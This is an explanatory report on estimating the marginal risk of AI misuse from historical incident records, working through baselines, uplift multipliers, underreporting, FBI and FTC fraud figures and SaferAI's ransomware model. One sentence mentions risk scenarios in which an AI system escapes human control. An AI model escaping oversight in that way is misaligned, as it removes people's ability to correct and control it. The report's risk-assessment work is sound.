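# Using historical incident data to estimate marginal AI risk: where the method fails and what it can support

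## What marginal risk is and how past incidents enter the estimate

In AI risk assessment, marginal risk is the expected harm with an AI system available minus the expected harm in the same period without it. The idea matters most for misuse. People broke into company networks, ran frauds and tried to grow pathogens long before chatbots existed, so AI is not responsible for all the harm such people do now. To isolate the harm AI adds, an assessor needs a baseline, which is an estimate of the harm that would have happened anyway. The baseline usually starts from an incident catalogue, meaning any organised record of past events, such as a file of complaints to the police, a terrorism database or a collection of news reports.

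Estimating marginal risk means comparing the same year with and without an AI model, but only one of those versions happens. Suppose a country suffers 1,000 attacks in year one. Its companies then patch their systems and train their staff, which alone would cut the number to 800 in year two. But attackers start using a new AI model, and the number stays at 1,000. The model's marginal effect is 200 attacks, because 800 would have occurred without it. Someone who compared the two yearly totals would see no change and might conclude that the model did no harm.

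### Last year's risk and this year's risk without AI

Definitions in the AI literature do not always distinguish between these two comparisons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) applies the term to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and defines marginal risk as the extent to which a release "counterfactually" raises risk to society beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. Under that definition, the baseline in the example is the 800. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) advise policymakers to ask whether AI pushes risk above the "previous levels" that people already know from earlier technologies. Read literally, this makes the baseline the 1,000 of year one, and the marginal risk is zero. Their illustration is the risk from search engines, so they probably meant what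 older tools still allow people to do today, which is much closer to the counterfactual sense. Still, an assessor who follows the wording will use last year's figures as the baseline.

Other fields have faced the same ambiguity and written rules to resolve it. The US Environmental Protection Agency (2017) defines a baseline as the best assessment of the world absent the proposed regulation. The 2003 version of Circular A-4, the White House's general guidance on regulatory analysis, and the 2023 proposal to revise it both encourage agencies to forecast the world without the rule, taking into account changes in markets and other outside conditions (GW Regulatory Studies Center, 2023). In environmental damage assessment, the Joint Assessment Team's *Baseline* (2003), a set of slides for a meeting of officials on the subject, defines the baseline for a polluted resource as the condition it would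 be in today had the release not occurred, and warns that this may differ from its condition before the release. For example, if a river was already recovering when the chemicals reached it, a before-and-after comparison would understate the damage.

A baseline is a forecast, even for a year that is already over, and past incidents are part of the data used to make it. An assessor must also decide whether the baseline excludes all useful modern AI (a pre-AI baseline) or only the system under assessment (a current-AI baseline).

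### Where history enters the assessment

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a framework for working through a marginal-risk claim. They wrote it for open-weight models, but little in it depends on that. It has six steps:

1. Threat identification: name the kind of misuse, the likely attackers and their resources, and how they would go about it.
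2. Existing risk: establish how much of this harm society already faces without the model.
3. Existing defences: describe what already limits the harm, from spam filters to criminal law.
4. Evidence of marginal risk: ask what the model adds, given that risk and those defences.
5. Ease of defence: ask how defenders could respond to the addition, possibly with AI of their own.
6. Uncertainty and assumptions: state what the analysis takes for granted, for example about how fast models will improve.

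Past incidents inform the estimates of existing risk and existing defences. Kapoor and colleagues work through two cases, the first of which is sexualised images of real people made without their consent. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and by 2020 a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced over 100,000 of them with simpler techniques. The existing risk was therefore well above zero, but Kapoor and colleagues still judged the marginal risk considerable, because open image models let people without expertise target a specific person and because plausible defences looked hard to build. In the second case, the automated search for software vulnerabilities, they judged the marginal risk low. Attackers already had tools for the job, defenders could use the same tools, and the team knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models. That judgement applied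 to the models of early 2024 and relied partly on an absence of known cases, which is weak evidence because criminals have reason to hide their methods.

Existing defences deserve as much attention as existing risk, though they are easier to forget. A count of past break-ins includes only attacks that got past the defences of the time. If those defences have since changed, the same attackers with the same tools would now succeed a different number of times. Using an old count in the existing-risk step therefore assumes that the defences have stayed the same.

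Kapoor and colleagues assessed seven published misuse analyses against the framework and found six incomplete. They added that this did not make the studies wrong, but that the studies were not enough on their own to show that open models increase the risk. They also conceded that the framework cannot account for risks nobody has thought of yet. Incident records have a similar limit, because they contain no entries for kinds of harm that have not yet happened.

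The framework is a checklist and doesn't produce a figure. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how the research group SaferAI uses historical data to produce one. SaferAI first estimates every parameter of a scenario for a world in which attackers don't use large language models, then adds the models' effect. For the first set of estimates, it relies heavily on base rates (how often an event has occurred in a defined population over a defined period), case studies and incident reports. Historical data also affect which scenarios it models, because it favours those that past data show to be prevalent, with a few novel ones for variety. A type of attack that is rarely recorded may therefore be excluded before anyone has assigned it a probability.

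Specialists review the baseline figures, and Murray and colleagues tested this review on a small scale. They gave one cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to assess, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons given for them, and he objected to all three. This suggests that expert review can catch planted errors, but it is weaker evidence that review catches errors in the incident record, because an expert who learned the field from the same reports would share those errors.

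### Baseline and uplift

Uplift is the increase that AI gives an attacker in the number, success rate or damage of attacks. Assessors often state it as a multiplier. If B is the baseline and AI multiplies it by m, the risk with AI is B × m, and

marginal risk = (B × m) − B = B × (m − 1).

In the example B is 800 and m is 1.25, which gives 800 × 0.25 = 200.

The multiplier usually has several parts. SaferAI's companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), separates the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the probability of success and the damage per successful attack. All four contributed to its results, and none dominated. Because these factors multiply, a 20% increase in each would slightly more than double the total.

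Researchers can measure part of this in a laboratory with an uplift study. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's safety framework that describes such a study as comparing the abilities of a group with access to a model and a group without. The study can show that people with the model finish a task more often, but not how many people are trying to commit the crime or what they would have achieved with a search engine and more time. To estimate those, the assessor has to return to B and the historical record.

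If a bad record makes B too high by a quarter, the formula gives a marginal risk that is also too high by a quarter. An assessor who took year one's 1,000 attacks as the baseline and used the correct multiplier of 1.25 would report 250 extra attacks when the true number was 200. If the baseline is a third of its true value, the estimated marginal risk will be too, however good the uplift study.

An inflated baseline exaggerates marginal risk in a forecast, because the assessor multiplies by the baseline. In retrospective studies, assessors more often subtract the baseline from the harm that occurred, so an inflated baseline understates marginal risk. For example, subtracting the same mistaken baseline of 1,000 from the 1,000 attacks in year two makes the AI effect appear to be zero. Calling a baseline "conservative" is therefore uninformative unless the assessor says which calculation it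 will be used in.

The multiplier also doesn't work for some harms. If an attack was impossible before AI, B is zero and no value of m produces the right answer. Murray and colleagues note a related difficulty with scenarios in which an AI system escapes human control, which have no baseline in the ordinary sense. In such cases, the assessor can't use historical rates and has to estimate the added harm directly.

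### From events to entries in a catalogue

So far the example has assumed that somebody can count attacks. In practice people count entries in a catalogue, and an event becomes an entry only if someone notices it, someone reports it and the catalogue's keeper includes it:

recorded count = true events × share detected × share reported × share included.

The reporting rate is the share of real events that end up in the catalogue. It equals the share of events that are detected, times the share of detected events that are reported, times the share of reported events that are catalogued.

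Criminologists have studied this chain for decades. *The Impact of Measurement Error in Regression Models* (Pina-Sánchez, Buil-Gil and colleagues, 2023) describes it as nested sets: all crimes, those that the victim is aware of, those that reach the police and those that the police record. According to a 2018–19 survey of victims in England and Wales, the police learned of about 90% of motor vehicle thefts and 60% of burglaries, but only 37% of crimes overall. Frauds and cybercrimes are often lost at the first step because the victim never learns of them.

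Epidemiologists run the same calculation backwards to estimate total infections from reported cases. *Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets* (Gibbons, Mangen and colleagues, 2014) gives an illustration in which 90% of infected people have symptoms, 60% of those see a doctor, and doctors' reports reach the health authorities for 55% of those. Each step keeps more than half of the cases, but together they keep only about 30%, so 1,000 reported cases represent roughly 3,400 infections.

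If the reporting rate is the same for both quantities being compared, underreporting biases an assessor's estimate of the difference between them but not of their ratio. Suppose there are 1,000 attacks in one case and 800 in the other, and 20% of each are reported. The counts become 200 and 160, so the ratio is still 1.25 but the difference shrinks from 200 to 40. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* (Cappelleri and Chambers, 2021) shows the same effect in a hypothetical clinical trial where 80% of treated patients and 40% of untreated patients respond. A questionnaire that misses half the responders in both groups would find 40% and 20%, which leaves the ratio at 2 but cuts the difference from 40 percentage points to 20.

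The cancellation holds only if there are no false entries. If the questionnaire identifies every responder but also wrongly counts 5% of non-responders as responders, the ratio in the same trial falls to 1.88. Hoaxes, duplicates and misclassified events would have the same effect on a ratio calculated from an incident catalogue.

When the reporting rate changes, neither the ratio nor the difference survives. Let it rise from 20% to 25% between the two years of the example:

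| | Year one | Year two without AI | Year two with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| True attacks | 1,000 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Entries at a steady 20% | 200 | 160 | 200 |
| Entries if the rate rises to 25% in year two | 200 | 200 | 250 |

Nobody observes the middle column. An analyst who has only the catalogue sees entries rise from 200 to 250, a 25% increase, in a year when the true number of attacks did not change. The correct uplift is also 25% (1,000 divided by 800), but the match is a coincidence. With the same AI effect, entries would have grown by 50% if the share of attacks recorded had risen to 30%, and fallen by 20% if that share had dropped to 16%.

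Reporting rates change over time. Gibbons and colleagues list public campaigns, intensive media coverage and legal duties to report among the factors that raise the recorded share of disease. A wave of news stories about AI scams could plausibly do the same for scams. AI may also change detection directly. If it makes fraudulent messages harder to recognise, fewer victims will realise what happened, and the reporting rate with AI will be lower than it would have been without AI in the same year. Then even the ratio between the last two columns of the table is wrong. Simulations in *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* show that the direction of the error depends on which group has more undetected cases. When 97.5% of cases were detected among vaccinated people and 92.5% among unvaccinated people, the median estimated odds ratio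 was 9% too high. When the two shares were swapped, it was 4% too low.

### Which past cases belong in the base rate

Even with a complete catalogue of incidents, the assessor would still have to decide which ones to count. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A reference class is the set of past cases treated as similar enough to the current case to supply its base rate. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) formally defines the problem as arising when a case belongs to two groups, neither of which contains the other, and the event has a different frequency in each.

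In one example, 99% of the people at a rodeo did not pay. The share was 10% among the boy scouts there and 33% among the Canadians. Alfred is a Canadian former boy scout. The probability that he did not pay is 99%, 10% or 33%, depending on which group is used, and the data do not determine which is right. Advice going back to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach is to use the narrowest class with reliable data. But the narrowest class here, Canadian former boy scouts, contains only Alfred.

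An assessor of AI risk has to choose a reference class, the set of past incidents used to estimate a rate. The ideal class would be attacks that used the particular new model, but there are none before its release. Widening the class adds cases but makes them less alike. To estimate the risk of a small criminal group attacking a hospital, for example, the assessor could use past attacks on hospitals or past attacks by small groups on any target, and the two will give different rates. The assessor also has to choose which years to include. Recent years are most like the present, but attackers may already have been using AI, while older years are free of AI but had different defences from today's.

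Roth and Tolbert argue that the reference class problem eases when somebody makes many predictions. If two statistical models disagree about thousands of hospital patients, those patients form a class whose outcomes will show that at least one model is wrong. This works well for hospitals, but it offers little help with a forecast of what one AI system will do to one country's attack rate next year, where there is a single outcome and no way to observe the alternative. Alan Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), had already separated two versions of the problem. He thought philosophers could dissolve the metaphysical version by accepting that every probability is relative to a condition, so that Alfred has several probabilities. He conceded that this leaves the epistemological problem of which probability to rely on, which is the problem an assessor faces.

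### Survivorship bias and base-rate drift

Survivorship bias is the error that comes from studying only cases that passed some filter, such as attacks that succeeded or plots that came to light. It can push an estimate up or down, depending on the parameter. A catalogue of successful attacks omits failures, so it makes attempts look rarer and success look more likely than they are. A catalogue of plots uncovered by police may over-represent careless plotters, which would make success look less likely than it is.

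Damage figures are especially vulnerable to selective reporting. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 attacks, 100 cost the victim $5 million each and 900 cost $10,000 each, for a total of $509 million. If newspapers report only the large ones, a catalogue of news reports will contain 100 attacks with an average loss of $5 million. Multiplying that count by that average gives $500 million, which is close to the true total because the missing attacks cost little. But an assessor who notices that the count is too low, and replaces it with the 1,000 from a survey of victims while keeping the $5 million average, gets $5 billion, about ten times the true total. Risk models that estimate frequency and damage separately, often from different records, are exposed to this error.

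Base-rate drift is change over time in the true frequency or severity of events, which makes older data misleading. Old data make the baseline too high if defences have since improved, as in the example of the 1,000 attacks, and too low if the attacker population has grown or targets have become more valuable. Drift is hard to distinguish from a change in the reporting rate, because both appear in the catalogue as an upward or downward trend. Using data from a longer period is the usual way to deal with having few incidents, but it increases the error from drift because it includes older incidents.

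A record with no incidents can also go out of date. Murray and colleagues remark that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on that risk. That bound holds for the people who were able and willing to attempt an attack in those years, with the tools they had then. If AI widens that group, the old bound no longer applies, but the record will look the same until the first attack.

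## Fraud complaints in the United States and estimates of AI-enabled fraud

Online fraud has far more recorded cases than most kinds of AI misuse. Americans file millions of scam complaints with federal agencies each year, and two agencies publish the total reported losses. An assessor who needs a baseline for AI-enabled fraud will probably start from one of these totals, as several widely quoted estimates do.

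### What the FBI and the FTC count

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects complaints through its website from victims or people acting for them. Analysts review complaints "as appropriate", assign a crime type and adjust the stated loss. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 1,008,597 complaints and $20.9 billion in losses for 2025. Fraud accounts for about 85% of the losses, and the rest comes from other internet crime such as data breaches. Complainants outside the United States account for almost $1.6 billion of the total losses.

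The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency, keeps a database of online and offline consumer fraud called the Consumer Sentinel Network. It combines reports made to the FTC with reports from nearly 180 other sources. The FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), a statement to Congress, puts the 2025 totals at 3 million fraud reports and $15.9 billion in losses. IC3 is one of the database's sources, so adding the two agencies' totals would count some losses twice. Many reports involve no loss. According to the FTC, 38% of people who reported a fraud in 2024 said they had lost money, up from 27% the year before.

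A victim who tells only a bank or the local police may appear in neither total. The GAO's *Government-wide Strategy Expeditiously Needed to Counter Scams* (2026) lists at least 13 federal agencies that work against scams, largely independently of each other.

Losses have grown much faster than complaints. Complaints to IC3 rose by 27% in five years, from 791,790 in 2020, while losses rose from $4.2 billion to $20.9 billion. The average loss per complaint rose from about $5,300 to $20,700. Losses in the FTC's data are also concentrated in a few very large cases. In the FTC's *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025), losses over $100,000 make up 5% of the 2024 loss reports from people aged 60 or over, but 68% of the money.

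### Complaints that mention AI

The FBI's 2025 figures are the first to include a category for AI, with 22,364 complaints (2.2% of the total) and $893 million in losses (4.3% of the total). The FBI applies the label when the information in a complaint "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". Analysts add labels of this kind when they review complaints, but they depend on what the victim wrote, and the definition does not require evidence that the criminal used AI. The iTnews story *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* describes $632 million of investment losses as "confirmed" AI-assisted fraud, but a mention of AI in a complaint does not confirm that AI was used.

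Victims can sometimes tell that a fraud involved AI. The FBI describes video job interviews in which the applicant's lip movements did not match the voice. A parent who gets a call from a cloned voice may realize the call was fake once the real child answers the phone. But someone who spent three months exchanging messages with a fake investment adviser has no way of knowing whether a person or a chatbot wrote them.

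The label can also include cases in which the criminal advertised AI but did not use it. The FTC has taken action against companies that made false claims about their AI products, including claims about earning money with them. A complaint that a website promised profits from an AI trading program refers to AI even if no such program existed. The $893 million is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for AI-enabled fraud.

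The FBI compares the $632 million with total investment losses of more than $8 billion and concludes that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. That is plausible, but the same gap would appear if most investment fraudsters did not use AI.

The average loss in an AI-labelled complaint is about $39,900, almost twice the average for all complaints. It would be easy to mistake this for a measure of uplift. Much of the difference arises because investment scams, which cause large losses, are so common in the AI category. Within individual crime types the pattern is mixed:

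| Crime type | Average loss, all complaints | Average loss, AI-labelled complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | $118,500 | $145,100 |
| Business email compromise | $123,000 | $224,100 |
| Tech or customer support | $44,700 | $33,900 |
| Confidence or romance | $40,100 | $30,400 |

The business email average comes from only 135 AI-labelled complaints, so a few large thefts could account for it.

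IC3 did not record the label before 2025, so nobody can calculate a growth rate from it yet. Sohail (2026), in *Scammers Are Weaponizing AI For Their Nefarious Goals*, quotes Jake Braun of the University of Chicago, who expects the number of AI complaints never to be this low again. He may well be right, but a higher number in 2026 would not prove that AI fraud had grown. If criminals used AI in 200,000 reported cases in both years, and 11% of the victims mentioned it in the first year and 16% in the second, the category would grow from 22,000 complaints to 32,000 with no change in the crime. Public warnings could raise the share of victims who mention AI, and the FBI helped to publish one about deepfake scams in September 2025. More convincing AI could lower that share.

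The FBI's figures for the first year are inconsistent. Its chapter on AI lists 7,623 AI-labelled complaints that also involve cryptocurrency, while its chapter on cryptocurrency lists 8,712 such complaints.

### From reported losses to total losses

The $150 billion figure comes from the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group. In a 2017 Bureau of Justice Statistics survey of 51,200 adults, 14% of fraud victims said they had reported the incident to the authorities. The federation's *The Scam Economy* (2026) divides IC3's total for 2024 by 0.14 to get $119 billion. The federation's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) updates the estimate to $148.2 billion for 2025, and TechSpot's *Online fraud is a $150 billion nightmare for Americans* (2026) rounds it up in its headline.

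The 14% is a share of incidents, but the group applies it to dollars. It acknowledges that victims may report large losses more often, in which case $148 billion is too high. The estimate is too low if many of the 14% went to local police who never passed the case to IC3. The survey also asked only individual adults about financial fraud, while IC3's total includes losses by businesses and by people abroad. Because the multiplier is fixed, the estimate grows at the same rate as reported losses, so growth in reporting would look the same as growth in fraud.

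Other surveys that the Consumer Federation of America cites would give very different totals. In a 2025 Pew poll, 26% of people who had lost money to an online scam or attack said they had contacted law enforcement. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance found about 10%. FTC survey research found that 2.6% of victims had reported to a government agency. Dividing IC3's total for 2025 by these rates gives about $80 billion, $209 billion and $803 billion.

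In its July update, the Consumer Federation of America says that AI-enabled fraud "added another $6.3 billion", which is $893 million times 7.1. But the $893 million is already part of IC3's $20.9 billion, so the $148.2 billion already includes the $6.3 billion. The multiplier also corrects only for victims who did not file a complaint, not for those who filed one without mentioning AI.

The FTC uses different reporting rates for small and large losses. They come from a 2020 study by Devesh Raval, who matched consumers named in the records of nine FTC cases against Sentinel to see how many had complained. On average, 2.0% had done so in cases with an average loss below $1,000, and 6.7% in cases with a higher average. The FTC divides the losses reported for 2024 by these rates:

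$154 million ÷ 0.02 + $12.6 billion ÷ 0.067 ≈ $196 billion.

None of the nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more, although losses of that size dominate the total. The FTC therefore repeated the calculation assuming that everyone who lost at least $10,000 had reported the loss, and the total fell to $31.3 billion.

| Estimate | Reported losses | Assumed reporting rate | Estimated total |
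|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer Federation of America, 2025 | $20.9 billion (IC3) | 14% | $148.2 billion |
| FTC, high, 2024 | $12.8 billion (Sentinel) | 2.0% below $1,000, 6.7% above | $195.9 billion |
| FTC, low, 2024 | $12.8 billion (Sentinel) | As above, but 100% from $10,000 | $31.3 billion |

The two FTC totals imply that losses of $10,000 or more make up about $11.8 billion of the $12.8 billion reported. The sixfold gap between the estimates depends entirely on the reporting rate for those losses, which the FTC concedes is not well understood. If victims reported half of those losses, the total would be about $43 billion, and if they reported a fifth, about $79 billion. A rate well above 6.7% seems likely, because people who have just transferred a large sum might recover some of it by filing a complaint. IC3's recovery team froze 58% of the money in the cases it took up in 2025. But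 some victims stay silent out of shame however much they lost, so a rate of 100% is not realistic.

The $500 billion figure is harder to trace. It appears, with no country specified, in the headline of Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026), the magazine's version of an investigation by the Associated Press and the documentary series FRONTLINE. For the United States, the reporters cite the FTC's estimate of close to $200 billion. The Consumer Federation of America mentions studies with reporting rates of 4 to 5%, and dividing IC3's 2025 total by 0.04 gives $522 billion, so someone may have calculated it that way. It could equally be a worldwide figure. An assessor should not use it as a baseline until its method is known.

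A victimisation survey bypasses the complaint system by asking a sample of the public whether they have experienced fraud. Surveys measure common, small frauds well but rare, large ones badly. The United States has roughly 267 million adults, so in a survey of 2,500, each respondent represents about 107,000 people. One respondent who lost $400,000 would add $43 billion to the national estimate, while a sample with no such person would miss those losses. People also hide fraud from interviewers. The Stanford Center on Longevity, quoted by the Consumer Federation of America, found that the resulting error was as high as 78% in some studies.

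Surveys are more useful than complaints for tracking trends. The Crime Survey for England and Wales includes questions about fraud every year, and its results don't depend on whether victims file complaints. If complaints rise and the survey estimate doesn't, the likely cause is a change in reporting. But a survey can't measure AI-enabled fraud much better than complaints can, because victims who didn't notice that the scammer used a chatbot won't mention it in an interview or a complaint.

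### Deloitte's projection of $40 billion

In 2024 the Deloitte Center for Financial Services projected that generative AI could raise US fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion in 2027. Its stated growth rate of 32% a year gives about $37 billion. The starting figure is within 2% of IC3's total for 2023, which covers all reported internet crime, with or without AI. Deloitte did not separate out the share due to AI, so the $40 billion includes all the fraud that would have happened anyway and is not an estimate of marginal risk.

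| Year | IC3 reported losses | Growth on previous year | Deloitte's path at 32% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | | |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | 64% | |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | 49% | |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | 21% | $12.3 billion |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | 33% | $16.2 billion |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | 26% | $21.4 billion |
| 2027 | | | $37.3 billion |

The projection has been fairly accurate so far. Losses would have to grow by 38% a year from their 2025 level to reach $40 billion in 2027, but if they kept growing at the 2025 rate, they would reach only about $33 billion that year.

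But the projection's accuracy is weak evidence about AI. IC3 losses also grew by a little over 30% a year from 2015 to 2020, rising from about $1 billion to $4.2 billion, and ChatGPT was not released until the end of November 2022. An analyst who knew nothing about generative AI could have made almost the same projection by extending the earlier trend.

The estimated effect of AI can change sign with the choice of baseline years. Losses grew by 57% a year from 2020 to 2022. At that rate they would have reached almost $40 billion in 2025, so the actual figure of $20.9 billion would imply that AI had prevented $19 billion of fraud. Extending the 21% growth of 2023 instead gives a baseline of $18.4 billion for 2025, which would imply that AI had added $2.5 billion. Neither estimate is very reliable, because the first baseline includes two years of exceptional growth during the pandemic and the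 second comes from a single year in which criminals already had ChatGPT.

### Other causes of the growth

Losses reported to IC3 rose by $4.3 billion in 2025. If AI had caused all of the AI-labelled losses, and there had been no such losses in 2024, AI would account for about a fifth of the increase. Counting unlabelled AI fraud would raise that share, and excluding labelled scams that would have succeeded without AI would lower it.

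More of the losses involve cryptocurrency than AI. The FBI recorded $11.4 billion of losses in complaints that mention cryptocurrency, more than half of the 2025 total. These losses grew by 22%, which accounted for about half of the year's increase in total losses. Depending on which of the FBI's inconsistent figures one uses, 74% or 83% of the AI-labelled losses also involved cryptocurrency. If a chatbot wrote the messages and the victim paid in a currency that investigators struggle to trace, the complaint provides no basis for dividing the loss between AI and cryptocurrency.

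The people committing fraud have also changed. The FBI attributes most cryptocurrency investment scams, which cost victims $7.2 billion in 2025, to organised groups in Southeast Asia that use trafficked people as forced labour. These groups work from compounds and can send more messages by holding more workers. If a compound starts using a chatbot, the marginal effect is only the fraud it commits beyond what the same workers would have managed by hand. That effect could be small where forced labour is plentiful, but much larger if AI allowed a few people elsewhere to run the same scam without a compound.

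A baseline from before the compounds existed would therefore be too low for today's fraud, even without AI. Police action does not reliably shrink this population. The reporters in Fortune traced one victim's money to a compound in Myanmar. Local authorities later destroyed much of it, but many of the operations moved, and new sites opened immediately.

Some of the growth comes from changes in reporting. The FTC cites two economists who found that a redesign of its reporting website substantially increased the number of reports, with the largest increase among older adults. Reporting changes may also have affected IC3's figures. Among people aged 60 or over, complaints about phishing (messages that impersonate a legitimate company to obtain personal details) rose from 2,856 in 2023 to 48,064 in 2025, while phishing complaints from people of all ages fell by 36%. The seventeenfold rise probably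 owes more to changes in how people filed complaints or how analysts sorted them, though criminals may also have turned to older targets.

Outreach to victims can have the same effect, though the best-known programme is too small to explain much. In Operation Level Up, the FBI identifies people who are losing money to cryptocurrency investment scams and warns them. It notified 3,780 people in 2025, of whom 78% had not known about the fraud. If everyone in that 78% had then filed a complaint for the average loss to such scams, they would have added about $350 million, less than 2% of IC3's total.

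### Trends that complaint data can support

Complaints are still useful for questions that don't require the true total, such as whether government impersonation is increasing. The FTC received 40% more reports of it in 2025 and attributes part of the rise to fake text messages about unpaid road tolls. IC3's complaints about the same crime rose by 87%, and the losses nearly doubled. The two sources overlap and differ on the size of the increase, but both point to a real increase, part of which has a known cause. Victims can describe a fake toll message accurately, which they often can't do with a chatbot, and an agency can warn the public about these messages without knowing how many people didn't report them.

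Comparisons between types of fraud are also more reliable than totals. According to the FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026), losses to scams that began on social media were eight times as high in 2025 as in 2020. Total losses reported to the FTC were about 5.3 times as high, so social media's share grew by roughly half. A general rise in reporting would not affect this comparison. It fails only if reporting changed more for social media scams than for others.

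An assessor can test claims about AI in the same way. In business email compromise, a criminal poses as an executive or supplier to redirect a payment, which fluent machine-written emails and cloned voices ought to make easier. The FBI recorded losses of $2.9 billion from this crime in 2023 and $3.0 billion in 2025, while losses to investment fraud rose by 89%. This small increase counts against the claim that AI has caused a surge in every kind of fraud it could plausibly help. It doesn't show that AI's marginal effect on business email compromise was zero, because companies and banks may have improved their defences over the same period.

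## The ransomware baseline in SaferAI's 2025 risk model

Ransomware is software that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand money to unlock them. Fraud records usually begin with a complaint from the victim, but ransomware records come largely from websites where gangs name their victims, surveys by companies that sell security products, and a few criminal convictions. SaferAI used all three sources for its cyber risk models. An appendix to *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* shows the full working for one baseline, ransomware against small and medium-sized firms.

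### Four factors and nine scenarios

SaferAI estimates yearly harm by multiplying the four factors of its cyber models. For the small-firm scenario, the most likely values are 10 criminal groups, 200 attempts per group each year, a 6.4% chance of success and about $0.8 million of damage:

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year.

There are nine such scenarios, which SaferAI arranged on a five-level scale of attackers from the research organisation RAND:

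| Attackers | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| One amateur with up to $1,000 | Phishing to redirect a firm's invoice payments |
| One to three people with about $10,000 | Data theft with bought passwords; phishing for logins to sell to other criminals |
| About ten professionals with about $1 million | Ransomware against small and medium firms; ransomware against large firms; flooding an online service with traffic |
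| Leading cyber-capable institutions | Sabotage of a regional electricity utility; sabotage of a large multi-state utility |
| The top cyber unit of a leading state | Espionage against a weapons maker, using malware that rewrites itself |

SaferAI took its initial list of attack types from Google's collection of attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. It then kept only scenarios in which it expected AI to give attackers more than negligible help. Its main finding, that AI raises the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios, therefore doesn't indicate what share of all cyberattacks AI makes worse.

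The baseline is pre-AI, meaning that any AI attackers have could not solve even the easiest test problem in the study. But most of the statistics behind it cover the two or three years before the paper came out in December 2025, when criminals already had chatbots. SaferAI argues that those models were weak, since in May 2024 GPT-4o solved only 12.5% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles. This makes it unlikely that AI use heavily distorted the statistics for complex break-ins, but it is less reassuring for phishing, which mostly requires fluent writing.

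### From 700 affiliates to ten groups

In most ransomware crime, an operator supplies the malware and the website, and affiliates break into companies and give the operator about 20% of any ransom. The attackers in the small-firm scenario are affiliate groups of about ten people.

Nobody keeps a register of affiliates, so SaferAI started from LockBit, once the most active operator, which had 193 of them in its prime. According to the cyber risk firm Kovrr, three operators were responsible for 53% of attacks. SaferAI assumed 150 affiliates for each of those three and 50 for each of five others, which makes 700. It then narrowed the 700 down with four shares:

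| Which affiliates remain | Share | Where the share comes from | Number left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of about ten people | One third | Assumption with no source | 200 (rounded down from 233) |
| Those attacking firms with $10–50 million in revenue | 40% | Kovrr: 39% of attacks hit such firms | 80 |
| Those that both encrypt and steal data ("double extortion") | 40% | The website Firewall Times | 32 |
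| Those that break in through a software flaw | 29% | A survey by the security company Sophos | About 10 |

None of these shares looks absurd, but small errors in them multiply. If all four were too low by a factor of 1.5, the true count would be about 50 groups instead of 10, because 1.5⁴ is about five. If all four were too high by the same factor, the true count would be about two. Four independent errors of that size would tend to partly cancel, and the combined error would typically be a factor of about 2.25. But the errors are probably not independent, because security companies learn about attacks from their own customers and may all miss the same victims.

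The 40% double-extortion share is the easiest figure to dispute. SaferAI's appendix also lists three companies that found data theft in 83%, 93% and 96% of ransomware cases. SaferAI chose 40% because it was the most directly usable figure, which is reasonable, since a case with data theft may not also involve encryption. But using the higher figures would roughly double the number of groups, to between 19 and 22.

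SaferAI gives a range of 1 to 40 groups around its estimate of 10. It calculated both ends by varying the shares but kept the starting number at 700, which is itself a guess. The appendix estimates that about 80 operators are active, but the 700 includes the affiliates of only eight. If the other 72 had ten affiliates each, the starting number would double.

The attacker population was also changing while these sources collected their data. Police disrupted LockBit in February 2024. Afterwards, the number of groups naming victims rose from 43 to 68, according to the security company Secureworks. Another count found 68 active groups in 2023 and 95 in 2024. Coveware, a ransom negotiation firm, reports that more affiliates are working alone. A baseline that treats LockBit at its peak as the typical operator therefore describes the market before the police disruption. More lone affiliates would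 lower the one-third share and more operators would raise the 700, but the records don't show which effect is larger.

### How many attacks a group attempts

SaferAI counts an attempt when a group launches an exploit against a vulnerable device it has already selected. SaferAI found no source that counts attempts by this definition, so it estimated the number in three ways.

The first estimate is based on working time. SaferAI assumed that half of all attacks fail after one day of work, a quarter fail after five days and a quarter take ten days. The average is 4.25 days, which SaferAI rounded up to five. If six of the ten members carry out attacks, the group could manage six a week. SaferAI thought this implausible for such a small organisation and halved it, which gives about 150 a year.

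SaferAI estimated the number of attempted attacks from the number of past successes. Its sources suggested that each attacker carries out three or four successful attacks a year. Dividing by an assumed success rate of 10% gives about 35 attempts per attacker each year, or 350 for a group of ten.

The third assumes that a group needs one paid ransom a month to keep its members motivated. If 10% of attempts succeed and 30% of those victims pay, the group needs 12 ÷ (0.10 × 0.30) = 400 attempts a year.

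SaferAI settled on 200 attempts, with a range of 75 to 500, because it put more weight on the working-time method. The other two methods use 10%, which conflicts with the 6.4% used elsewhere in the same model. At 6.4%, the second method gives about 550 attempts and the third gives 625, both above the range.

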